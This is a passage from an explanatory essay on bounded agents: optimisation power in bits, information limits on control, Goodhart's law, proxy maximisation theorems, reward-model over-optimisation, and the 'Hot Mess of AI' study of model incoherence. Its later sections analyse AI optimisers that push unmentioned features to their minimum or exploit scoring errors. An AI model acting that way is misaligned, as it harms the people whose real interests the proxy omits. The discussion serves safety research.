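Another reply is that the argument treats reward, value and utility as interchangeable. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, reward is a signal that changes how the system behaves, and value is a forecast of future reward. If a manager praises some of a trainee planner's plans, the praise is a reward that shapes her habits, and her forecast of future praise is a value estimate. Neither has to match the utility function that best describes her choices, since she might build a park knowing that her manager will dislike it. So evidence that a system has learned to predict reward doesn't show that it chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most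 reward.

How a learned evaluator treats a feature depends on the examples and the learning method. If all thousand towns have clean water, the planner's scores fit a weight of 0 on clean water as well as they fit a weight of 100. A method that favours small weights will set the weight to 0, so the evaluator will treat clean water as worthless, while a method that tracks uncertainty will leave the weight undetermined.

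### Worthless, settled or undecided

These treatments can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer offers the planner a plan that satisfies all her usual concerns but closes the town library, which she has not weighed.

| Method | Treatment of the library | Response to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Worthless, as it has no target | Accepts it |
| Aspiration adaptation | Worthless until she makes it a goal | Accepts it if she can't raise any of her targets |
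| Selective attention | Settled at its usual level, which here means open | Accepts it, assuming the library will stay |
| Incomplete preferences | Undecided | Cannot rank it against the present town |
| Learned evaluator | Worthless or undecided, depending on how it learned | Accepts it or reports that it can't tell |

If someone then points out that the library will close, the satisficing planner has no reason to reconsider unless she adds a target. The planner with selective attention may change her mind, because she valued the library all along and was wrong only about what would happen to it.

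A planner who can't rank two plans needs another rule for choosing between them. If she tosses a coin, the library has no more influence on the result than if she thought it worthless. If she defaults to keeping the town as it is, a single change she hasn't weighed is enough to block a plan. With forty features, almost every plan will change something she hasn't weighed, so she will hardly ever approve one.

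## How narrowly a bounded agent can steer outcomes

A planner who never thinks about the library may still get exactly the town she asks for. Whether grasping only part of a utility function weakens an agent's control depends on what the agent does with the features it hasn't grasped and on how we measure control.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, has a simple formula. If P₀ gives probabilities under the default distribution, the optimisation power of reaching an outcome o is

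OP(o) = log₂(1 / P₀(an outcome at least as good as o)).

Suppose the town planner now has twenty yes-or-no questions to settle, which gives 1,048,576 possible plans. Without her, a lottery would pick one, with each plan equally likely. If she gets her best plan built, the lottery had a one in 1,048,576 chance of doing as well, so her optimisation power is 20 bits. Getting the second-best plan built takes 19 bits, and getting one that just makes the top thousandth takes about 10.

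If she grasps only five of the features, she gets those five right and leaves the other fifteen to the lottery. A random draw would match her on all five one time in 32, so she exerts 5 bits of optimisation power over them, and 32,768 plans remain possible.

If we instead rank plans by everything she values, with all twenty features worth the same, her optimisation power averages only 2.9 bits. Her town has 12.5 good features on average, compared with 10 for a random town. A plan chosen at random averages 1.2 bits on the same ranking, because random plans are sometimes good, so an agent that does nothing still scores above zero on average.

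A second measure records only how far the agent has shifted the probabilities. If p₀ is the default distribution and p is the actual one, the divergence between them is

D = Σ p(o) × log₂(p(o) / p₀(o)), summed over all outcomes o.

An agent that doesn't change the default has a divergence of zero. A planner who settles five of the twenty features has a divergence of 5 bits, and one who settles all twenty has a divergence of 20 bits, whether or not the choices are good.

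Both measures depend on the default distribution. If the council would have built her best plan half the time anyway, getting it built takes only 1 bit. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first takes far more optimisation power, although both are equally easy to press. The commenter adds that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thinks finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem of saying how hard a task is.

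Neither measure counts effort. A planner who finds her best plan in a second scores the same as one who searches for a century.

Optimisation power also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a later measure by John Wentworth that takes this into account. It converts a utility function into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2^U(o). Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for that distribution.

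In the planner's original table, the best plan is worth 9 and the second-best 7, so getting the best instead of the second-best counts for 2 extra bits on Wentworth's measure and 1 on Yudkowsky's. Doubling every number in the table changes none of her choices, but it raises the difference on Wentworth's measure to 4 bits. Utilities have no natural unit, so Wentworth's measure can't be used to determine how much optimisation has taken place in absolute terms.

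### Short goals can have narrow targets

"Answer no to everything" is a goal anyone can remember. A planner who adopts it, and has the power to carry it out, ends up with exactly one plan, whether she faces twenty yes-or-no questions or three hundred. If all plans are equally likely by default, the divergence from that default is 20 bits for twenty questions and 300 bits for three hundred.

The planner who grasped five features steered loosely because she left the rest to a lottery. If she had instead answered no to the other fifteen questions, she would have settled on a single plan without understanding any more. So an agent with a weak grasp steers weakly only if it leaves alone the features it hasn't grasped.

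Memory limits how many targets an agent can choose among, but each target can still be as narrow as a single plan. By the earlier counting argument, an agent with B bits to describe its goal can aim at no more than 2^B targets. With ten bits, the planner can aim at 1,024 of the 2 × 10^90 plans for 300 features.

With so few targets available, her favourite plan is unlikely to be one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no features of equal value, and her best plan follows no pattern. An adviser who knows that plan can send her ten bits. If he uses them to give the right answers for ten features, and she answers no for the rest, she will match her best plan on about 505 features. If they have agreed beforehand on a list of 1,024 random plans, he can use the ten bits to identify the closest one, and she will match on about 551. Either way, she steers as narrowly as possible, to a single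 plan out of 2^1000, but gets nearly half the features wrong.

Yudkowsky argues from physics that an agent can care about too many features. Suppose an agent sets a switch to "on" without knowing its previous position. This removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the agent to release at least as much elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The agent still gains, because it doesn't care about the photon. He concludes that if our preferences didn't separate the features we care about from everything else, the second law would prevent us from ever optimising.

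An agent that cares about many things still seems able to get most of them right. For example, a sealed machine might have twenty switches, eight of them in unknown positions, so that 256 configurations are equally likely. The laws of physics are reversible, so nothing that happens inside the machine can map these onto fewer than 256. An agent that cares about only twelve switches can set all twelve correctly and shift the uncertainty to the other eight. An agent that cares equally about all twenty can, at best, ensure that the machine ends up in one of the 256 best configurations, which have 17.9 switches right on average, about two short of the full twenty. That would take a very intricate operation, but simply setting twelve switches and leaving eight to chance gets 16 right on average.

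### How control fades with distance

The planner gives her answers to builders, who pass their work to maintenance crews, and each stage can introduce errors. Information theory puts an upper limit on how much control she still has over the outcome.

Suppose an agent's action affects a distant outcome through a series of stages, each depending only on the one before. We compare the actual probabilities at each stage with the default ones, assuming that only the agent's behaviour differs and that later stages respond to any given input in the same way in both cases. The divergence from the default then stays the same or shrinks at every step, so the agent can't exert more bits of optimisation on the outcome than on its own action.

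The proof splits the divergence for two neighbouring stages in two ways:

D(M₁ and M₂) = D(M₁) + D(M₂ given M₁) = D(M₂) + D(M₁ given M₂).

Because M₂ responds to M₁ in the same way in both cases, D(M₂ given M₁) is zero. Divergences are never negative, so D(M₂) can't exceed D(M₁).

Suppose the builders carry out each of the planner's twenty answers correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise do the opposite. Maintenance crews later make the same kind of error at the same rate.

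| Stage | Chance that each feature matches her answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 1.00 | 20 bits |
| The finished town | 0.90 | 10.6 bits |
| The town after maintenance | 0.82 | 6.4 bits |

The same theorem limits what a video-game player can do. Someone who controls 10,000 on-or-off inputs a second for an hour makes 36 million binary choices. If she can guarantee some event, random inputs would produce it with probability at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. But if the default is to press nothing, any press has zero probability by default, so its divergence from the default is infinite. The theorem then still holds but no longer limits what she can do.

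The limit on steering holds even when someone uploads a short program that starts a powerful optimiser, which then rearranges the world. Random typing would produce a given 1,000-bit program with probability 1 in 2^1000, so the rearranged world had at least that chance of arising by default. It therefore counts for at most 1,000 bits of steering, however thoroughly the optimiser changes things. The sender also needs more bits to choose the optimiser's target. If she sends only enough to start it, it pursues whatever target it already has.

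This answer preserves the theorem, but it also shows that the number of bits may be a poor measure of the size of an effect. The 1,000-bit limit comes from a default distribution in which a computer capable of running the program already exists. The world the optimiser produced might be extremely improbable under a default in which every arrangement of matter is equally likely.

### What observation adds

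The theorem covers an agent that acts only once. An agent that can see and correct an error can act again at a later stage, so its control need not fade in the same way.

Touchette and Lloyd studied this kind of feedback in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. As *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states their result, a single action based on observation can reduce a system's entropy by at most

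ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I,

where the first term on the right is the largest reduction the agent could achieve blindly, and I is the mutual information between the controller and the system, meaning how many bits the controller's state carries about the system's.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the agent can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's final state, since a flipped random switch is still random. With a perfect sensor, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up on. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time supplies 0.53 bits. If the agent flips the switch whenever this sensor reads "off", the switch ends up on with a probability of 0.9, and the uncertainty falls by the same 0.53 bits.

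With 300 such switches and a sensor that supplies 10 bits in all, the agent can remove at most 10 of the 300 bits of uncertainty. High dimensionality does defeat a bounded agent here, but because there are too many switches to observe. A simpler utility function over the same switches wouldn't give the agent a better sensor. An agent that could force every switch off, whatever its position, would remove all 300 bits without looking. Engineers face a version of the observation problem in turbulent flows, which have very many dimensions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats controlling such systems as using sensor information to reduce uncertainty, and applies the method to reducing drag.

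The limit concerns how much uncertainty an agent can remove. The number of outcomes it can choose among is not limited in the same way, because observing one bit can add more than one bit of choice, as can happen when an agent learns a password.

Suppose a system outputs a million-bit message if it comes with the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zeros. Without the password, an agent has a 1 in 2^50 chance of getting a message through, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit of the output. Once it learns the password, it can produce any of 2^1,000,000 outputs, so 50 bits of observation have increased its control by about a million bits.

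This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd. Without the password, the output is almost certain to be zeros, so there is hardly any uncertainty to remove. The password gives the agent more targets but doesn't make them narrower, because each was already a single output.

The example is arguably artificial, because somebody has built a lock and put a powerful system behind it. An agent also needs to know how the system works, and a full account of its rules might take far more than 50 bits. But a few facts about how the world works can have a similar effect. A chemist who learns which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, can make huge quantities of fertiliser. Bounded agents benefit from arrangements like these, which let them control a great deal with little knowledge, as long as the arrangements serve their goals.

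### Steering on a fixed budget

Some models of bounded rationality penalise the divergence itself. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe a decision maker who weighs expected utility against a penalty for processing information. If that penalty is negligible, the agent maximises expected utility. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) similarly treats deliberation as a penalised change from an agent's initial probabilities to its final ones.

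In a simple version, the agent chooses the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(o) × U(o) − (1/b) × Σ p(o) × ln(p(o) / p₀(o)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence from the default, measured with natural logarithms, and 1/b is its price. The solution is

p(o) = p₀(o) × exp(b × U(o)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the quantity to be maximised as (ln Z − D) / b, where D is now the divergence between whatever p the agent chooses and this solution. It is largest when D is zero. If b is close to 0, the agent barely departs from the default, and as b grows it concentrates on the best outcomes.

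With equal default chances and b = 0.5, the best of the planner's original eight plans has a probability of 0.53. Her expected utility rises from 4.4 to 7.5, with a divergence of just under 1 bit. If she had used a whole bit to guarantee a school and left the rest to chance, her expected utility would have been 6.75. She does better by adjusting each plan's probability according to its value.

An agent has a budget of 10 bits to influence a number of yes-or-no features. Each feature is worth one point if it turns out well, and by default a fair coin decides each one. The best strategy is to spread the budget evenly across the features.

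| Features | Bits for each | Chance that each turns out well | Good features beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 186 |

With ten features, the agent fixes every one. With a thousand, it raises the probability that each is good from 0.50 to about 0.56, and an observer watching any single feature would hardly notice the steering. Yet the agent gets about 59 more good features than expected by chance, and a random plan would do as well only about one time in 9,000. The number of extra good features grows roughly with the square root of the total number of features. The divergence is 10 bits in every row, so adding features spreads the agent's influence more thinly without reducing it. If the features differ in value, the agent shifts the probabilities of the more valuable ones further.

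This is the best support so far for the argument from size, because extra features do weaken the agent's control over each one. But it depends on divergence being the right measure of the agent's limits. Answering no to a thousand questions has a divergence of 1,000 bits, a hundred times the budget, although the rule takes almost no memory or thought. Conversely, for the planner who had to place clashing venues on two sides of a river, choosing any one plan has the same divergence as choosing the best, but finding the best may take far longer. The model fits an agent limited by how far it can depart from its habits better than one limited mainly by memory and computing time.

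### Evidence from AI systems

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They ran each model on the same task at least thirty times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

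Coding tasks are a simple case because an automatic test either passes or fails. Suppose a model passes a test with probability q. Its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is q. This is the chance that the model would pass if it tried again after failing. A more reliable model therefore counts as more incoherent on any single test. For example, a model that passes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9, and one that never passes scores 0.

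The tasks included two sets of multiple-choice questions, 500 software problems and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. On the software problems, errors also became more common as models took more actions, so a rising pass rate can't explain the trend.

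Because longer reasoning may simply reflect a harder question, Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then reflect the questions and might appear with any model.

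The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

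They also report an earlier survey in which five people ranked sixty entities, including animals, humans, organisations and AI models, by intelligence. Six other people ranked the same entities by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. With only eleven raters, the survey is evidence about how people use these words, and little evidence about how tightly intelligent systems steer outcomes.

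The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though it hits nearly the same target every time, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single incoherence score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

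Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, apologised that the accompanying blog post was sloppy. He and his colleagues revised it to make clear that the measure is separate from the overall error rate and from how consistent a model's successful attempts are. He still thinks the measure matters for safety, because a model whose errors are mostly variance is less likely to pursue the same wrong goal repeatedly.

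RobertM's example is decisive on how narrowly a system steers, because that depends on the total spread of its outcomes, and variance can account for a large share of the error even when the spread is tiny. The study does show that averaging can reduce the spread. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

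In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues also claim that the number of constraints needed to make a system progress steadily towards a goal often grows exponentially with the dimension of its state space, the set of all conditions the system can be in. The paper makes the related claim that systems which optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost never be one.

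RobertM replies, quoting an answer from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that can do arithmetic or write grammatical English. Training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says it supports his point that developers have to work hard to get any useful property.

The exponential claim has no proof, and whether it holds depends on what counts as a constraint. If a system has no known structure, we might have to specify its behaviour separately in every region of its state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with dimension. But the single rule "move halfway to the target in every direction" produces steady progress in any number of dimensions. The experiment with bowl-shaped functions doesn't test the claim, because every function in it had four dimensions.

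## What happens to the features an approximation leaves out

A planner can settle every feature of a town while thinking about only a few of them. What happens to the other features depends mostly on whether changing them gets her more of the ones she is thinking about. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that treats its number of publications as a measure of research success. At first, publications and research success increase together. But the researchers have limited time, and eventually they add to the count by publishing variations of the same paper, so their work becomes less original and less significant. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

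### Maximising a proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent that changes the world step by step to increase a proxy utility. An outcome is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. True utility rises with each of the n features, while proxy utility rises with each of only k of them, where k is less than n, and does not depend on the other, unmentioned features.

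A cost function c limits what the agent can achieve. An outcome s is feasible if

c(s) ≤ 0, and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every feature i,

where bᵢ is the lowest value that feature i can take. The cost rises with every feature, so having more of anything uses up some shared resource. All three functions are continuous.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on an outcome that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Suppose a town has reached the proxy's maximum, but its library, which the proxy ignores, still has funding above the minimum. Cutting that funding slightly would lower the total cost without changing the proxy utility. Because the cost function is continuous, the agent could then spend some of the saving on a feature the proxy includes. The new outcome would be feasible and have a higher proxy utility, so the old one was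 not the maximum.

This proof uses no facts about true utility, so it doesn't show that the result is bad. To see how true utility behaves, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommendation website with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the agent increased the proxy, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Using any other pair of features as the proxy also eventually led to a loss of true utility.

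The best outcome in this example gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, its maximum gives each of them about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of 14.1. Suppose the site starts with 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 16. The agent can pass through the best outcome, but it will continue to the proxy's maximum.

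The loss grows with the number of features the proxy leaves out. If there are n features and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 25n, the best outcome again gives each feature 5. Maximising a proxy that adds up only k of the features achieves √(k/n) of the best total. This is 71 per cent with two features out of four, and 10 per cent with three out of 300.

But the loss also depends on diminishing returns. If the limit applied to the sum of the features instead of the sum of their squares, the agent could move resources from one feature to another without changing the total. Every unmentioned feature would still end at its minimum, yet true utility would be as high as possible.

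### When the proxy's maximum is worse than the starting point

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a condition, called compactness, that guarantees a bad result. For any level of true utility, we take all the outcomes that reach that level and satisfy c(s) ≤ 0, ignoring the lower limits on the features. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded. Loosely, an agent that keeps changing the features in any one direction must eventually violate the constraint or fall below that level of utility.

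If the compactness condition holds, true utility can provably fall below any level we choose, whatever the proxy, provided that a feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. He considers two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below 0, and an outcome is feasible if

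2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best outcome has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3) and reduces y only when it has to. It then passes through these outcomes:

| x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The agent first uses up spare resources, which raises true utility. It then trades beauty for happiness at a worsening rate, giving up the last unit of beauty for only 0.08 units of happiness. True utility ends at 4.25, below its starting value of 6.

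An agent that starts at (2, 2) reaches the same final outcome, but its true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one agent loses and the other gains. The second agent gains because beauty cannot fall below 0. It would lose too if beauty could fall much further.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks outcomes the same way x + y does, so the agent that starts at (3, 3) still ends up worse off. But every outcome has a utility of at least 0, so the set of feasible outcomes that reach this level includes ones with arbitrarily little beauty and is unbounded. Neth points out independent reasons to prefer bounded utility functions, since unbounded ones cause trouble under uncertainty.

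He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible outcome that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Since maximising the proxy pushes all of these features to their minimum, it can't lead to the best outcome. Minimal Balance holds for both starting points in the example, so it is compatible with a proxy that improves on doing nothing.

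Actual Balance holds when some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum and every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave the agent worse off than it began. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no feasible outcome without beauty has a true utility above 4.25, which is less than the utility at (3, 3). It fails at (2, 2). The condition depends only on how true utility orders outcomes, so it applies equally to the bounded function.

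Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the only further step is to judge that the world would be worse with a certain feature at its minimum. Neth defends this judgement by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things are often the way they are for a reason. This argument is more persuasive for a prosperous town than for one where nearly everything is going badly.

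Actual Balance is also hard to satisfy when there are many features, because it compares the starting point with outcomes in which only one feature is at its minimum. In the example with 300 features and a limit on the sum of squares, an outcome with one feature at 0 can still have 99.8 per cent of the best total, so the start must be better than that. Neth's argument would still work with the weaker condition that the start is better than every feasible outcome in which all the features missing from the proxy are at their minimum. If the proxy mentions three of the 300 features, any start with more than 10 per cent of the best total meets this condition. Under the weaker condition, proxy failure is easier to establish when the utility function has more features.

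### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth argues that anyone who wants to apply decision theory faces a dilemma. A broad utility function, sensitive to many features, may capture what matters, but nobody can write it down and use it. A narrow one, such as profit or gross domestic product, is easy to use, but maximising it eventually does harm.

An agent has to weigh this harm against the utility it would lose in avoiding it. In Neth's example, maximising the proxy gives a true utility about 2.4 below the best attainable. If finding and maximising the true function would use up 3 units of utility, the agent does better to use the proxy. But an agent that starts at (3, 3) does better still by doing nothing.

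Preferences that satisfy the axioms maximise a utility function, even if nobody has written it down. Neth argues that this guarantees only consistency. For example, an agent that maximises publications also satisfies the axioms.

The claim that broad functions are unusable is less secure, because some follow short rules, such as counting yes answers, and some programs, such as Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, never calculate a utility. The dilemma applies most clearly to values that follow no short rule, in situations nobody has evaluated in advance.

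The claim about narrow functions also has limits, because Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how soon true utility starts to fall. A shop that uses profit to choose between two suppliers is unlikely to drive everything else to its minimum.

### Features that do not compete

The theorem assumes that every feature uses up a shared resource. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, wrote that the result relies heavily on such assumptions.

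Suppose the residents of a town value its old street names, and the planner's proxy is the number of school places. Renaming a street neither saves nor costs anything, so the step in the proof where the agent makes a cut and spends the saving no longer works. The proxy has the same maximum whatever the streets are called, so maximising it does not determine their names.

The street names will stay as they are if the agent avoids pointless changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this condition precise by defining an efficient agent, which never chooses an outcome if another feasible outcome has at least as high a proxy utility, keeps every feature at least as close to its starting value, and keeps at least one feature closer. An efficient agent would not rename a street, because restoring the old name would leave the cost and the proxy utility unchanged and bring one feature closer to its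 starting value.

Some features that an approximation leaves out may improve. If healthier children need less help in class, spending on school meals could free enough money for extra school places. The planner would then improve the meals as long as the savings exceeded the cost, even if she did not value children's health.

| How the unmentioned feature affects resources | Where maximising the proxy leaves it |
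|---|---|
| Reducing it frees resources | At its minimum |
| Changing it makes no difference | At its default, if the agent avoids pointless changes |
| Increasing it frees resources | As high as continues to pay |

A feature that the proxy leaves out can start to compete with it when the agent gains new options. If a company offers to pay for the right to name a street, the planner gives up the old name to fund more school places. An agent with more knowledge and power will find more such offers. Land, energy and time are scarce, and most things people value need some of each, so an agent that always wants more of its proxy will eventually come into conflict with most of them. A satisficing agent might avoid this conflict. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at (3, 3) and aims only for an x of 3.5 can reach it without reducing beauty.

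The agent's lack of control can also protect features the approximation leaves out. Neth observes that outside events may stop the agent from pushing them to their minimum, but he thinks it unwise to count on this.

### Choosing the outcome with the luckiest error

An agent can also go wrong when its score covers every feature but contains random errors. Because the errors are part of the score, an agent that chooses the outcome with the highest score tends to choose one with a large error. The same choice leaves a feature at its average if that feature is missing from the score and unrelated to it.

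Suppose there are a hundred yes-or-no features and therefore 2^100 outcomes. Each outcome's utility is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's score for an outcome is the outcome's utility plus an independent error from the same distribution. No real agent could score this many outcomes, but the example shows what happens as search becomes very thorough.

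The best outcome has a utility of about 11.5. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score is about 16.3. Since utility and error have the same variance, utility makes up half of any given score on average. The outcome with the highest score therefore has an expected utility of about 8.2, or 71 per cent of the best outcome's utility.

This share equals the correlation between score and utility, which is

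1/√(1 + r²),

where r is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of utility. If the errors are three times as spread out as the utilities, the agent still gets 32 per cent of the best attainable utility. The share is about the same for a search of a million outcomes, so the agent keeps gaining as it searches more widely.

The agent in the example will be disappointed, because it expects 16.3 and gets 8.2. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. The agent can correct its expectations by halving every score, but this doesn't change which outcome it chooses. If some scores are noisier than others, the agent should reduce those by more, which can lead it to a better choice.

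The result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme values very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that more frequent extreme errors can make further selection useless or harmful. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. The largest of 2^100 such errors is around ten billion, while the best utility is still about 11.5, so the outcome with the highest score is almost certainly the one with the largest error. Its expected utility is 0, the same as for an outcome chosen at random.

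*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for an agent that accepts only outcomes scoring above some threshold. If error and utility are independent, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme utilities, the expected utility of an accepted outcome returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If extreme errors are rare enough and utility has no upper limit, expected utility instead grows without limit.

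El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective an agent should be when extreme errors are common. If score and utility have a correlation of 0.9, narrowing the choice to less than about the top half of options may do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. To choose safely from the top 1 per cent, the agent needs a correlation of 0.99995.

### Errors that depend on utility

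Errors are often correlated with utility. For example, a town with serious problems may have more to hide, so a planner may overrate the worst towns. If utility and error are normally distributed with equal spread, the agent gets 71 per cent of the best attainable utility when the two are uncorrelated, 50 per cent when their correlation is −0.5, and 87 per cent when it is +0.5.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependent errors of this kind. It shows that when utility and error are jointly normal and utility varies more than error, the correlation between score and utility among the selected outcomes falls towards zero as the agent selects for higher scores. The paper calls this case benign because expected utility still keeps rising.

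They also construct a case where utility cannot fall below 0 and outcomes with low utility tend to have larger errors. As the agent demands higher scores, expected utility falls towards 0, the worst possible value. In one version, once the required score is high enough, each doubling cuts expected utility to about a quarter of its previous value.

An approximation can fail even when extreme values are rare and its errors average zero at every level of utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre outcomes, those with a utility between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent scores all other outcomes perfectly. A score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre outcome with a large error, because a utility of 10 is much rarer than an error that large. Kwa and colleagues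 state that expected utility approaches 0 as scores rise, but the limit is 1, because outcomes near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. With either limit, outcomes with a utility far above 1 exist, but the agent almost never finds them.

Limiting how far the agent departs from its default behaviour doesn't always help. Developers often train language models with a penalty on this departure, like the one in Ortega and Braun's model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme scores are common enough, an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no departure from its default behaviour and no real gain in utility.

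Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. By default, an error above 1,000 occurs one time in a billion. An agent that raises this frequency to one time in a hundred increases its average score by about 15, using about 0.2 bits. If it instead makes errors above a million occur one time in 100,000, it gets the same increase using about 0.0004 bits.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two reward models, and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot with one of them. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the result for one set of random strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. An agent that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, while diverging from its original behaviour by about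 19 bits.

These tests measured scores, and the errors in those scores could be distributed differently. Other researchers have found that optimising a reward model too much reduces true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and utility are related.

### Changing the proxy

One remedy is to change the proxy before optimizing it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the change in true utility from spending a small amount of the shared resource on it. At the outcome (2, 3) in Neth's example, a small increase in x uses half as much of the resource as the same increase in y, so x has twice the sensitivity of y.

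Suppose a person regularly tells the agent to trade off the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one, leaving everything else fixed. The agent moves resources to where they do more good, and the person then chooses a new pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible outcome, assuming compactness, smooth functions and returns that do not increase. The person never has to describe the whole utility function, and with 300 features she needs to know 300 sensitivities at each step.

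But each sensitivity is a fact about true utility, and Neth and a NeurIPS reviewer both object that someone who could measure these sensitivities would have much less need for a proxy. She must also be able to measure every feature, including those she left out because they were hard to measure, since any feature might become part of the next pair.

If the agent could keep all the other features fixed, every gain in the proxy would be a gain in true utility. But the same reviewer points out that features can change without the agent. If a tree is growing and the proxy leaves out its height, the agent has to keep cutting it back. A better rule would compare the world with how it would have been without the agent, so that the tree could grow. The agent would then have to predict the default value of every feature the proxy leaves out, and possibly nobody has a full list of those features.

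Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that may change unmentioned features but doesn't waste resources. If the proxy covers the most sensitive features, small increases in the proxy will increase true utility. The person has to update the proxy before the agent moves too far, so the agent must work slowly enough for her to keep up. If the agent could waste resources, it might do enormous damage for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

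### Stopping early

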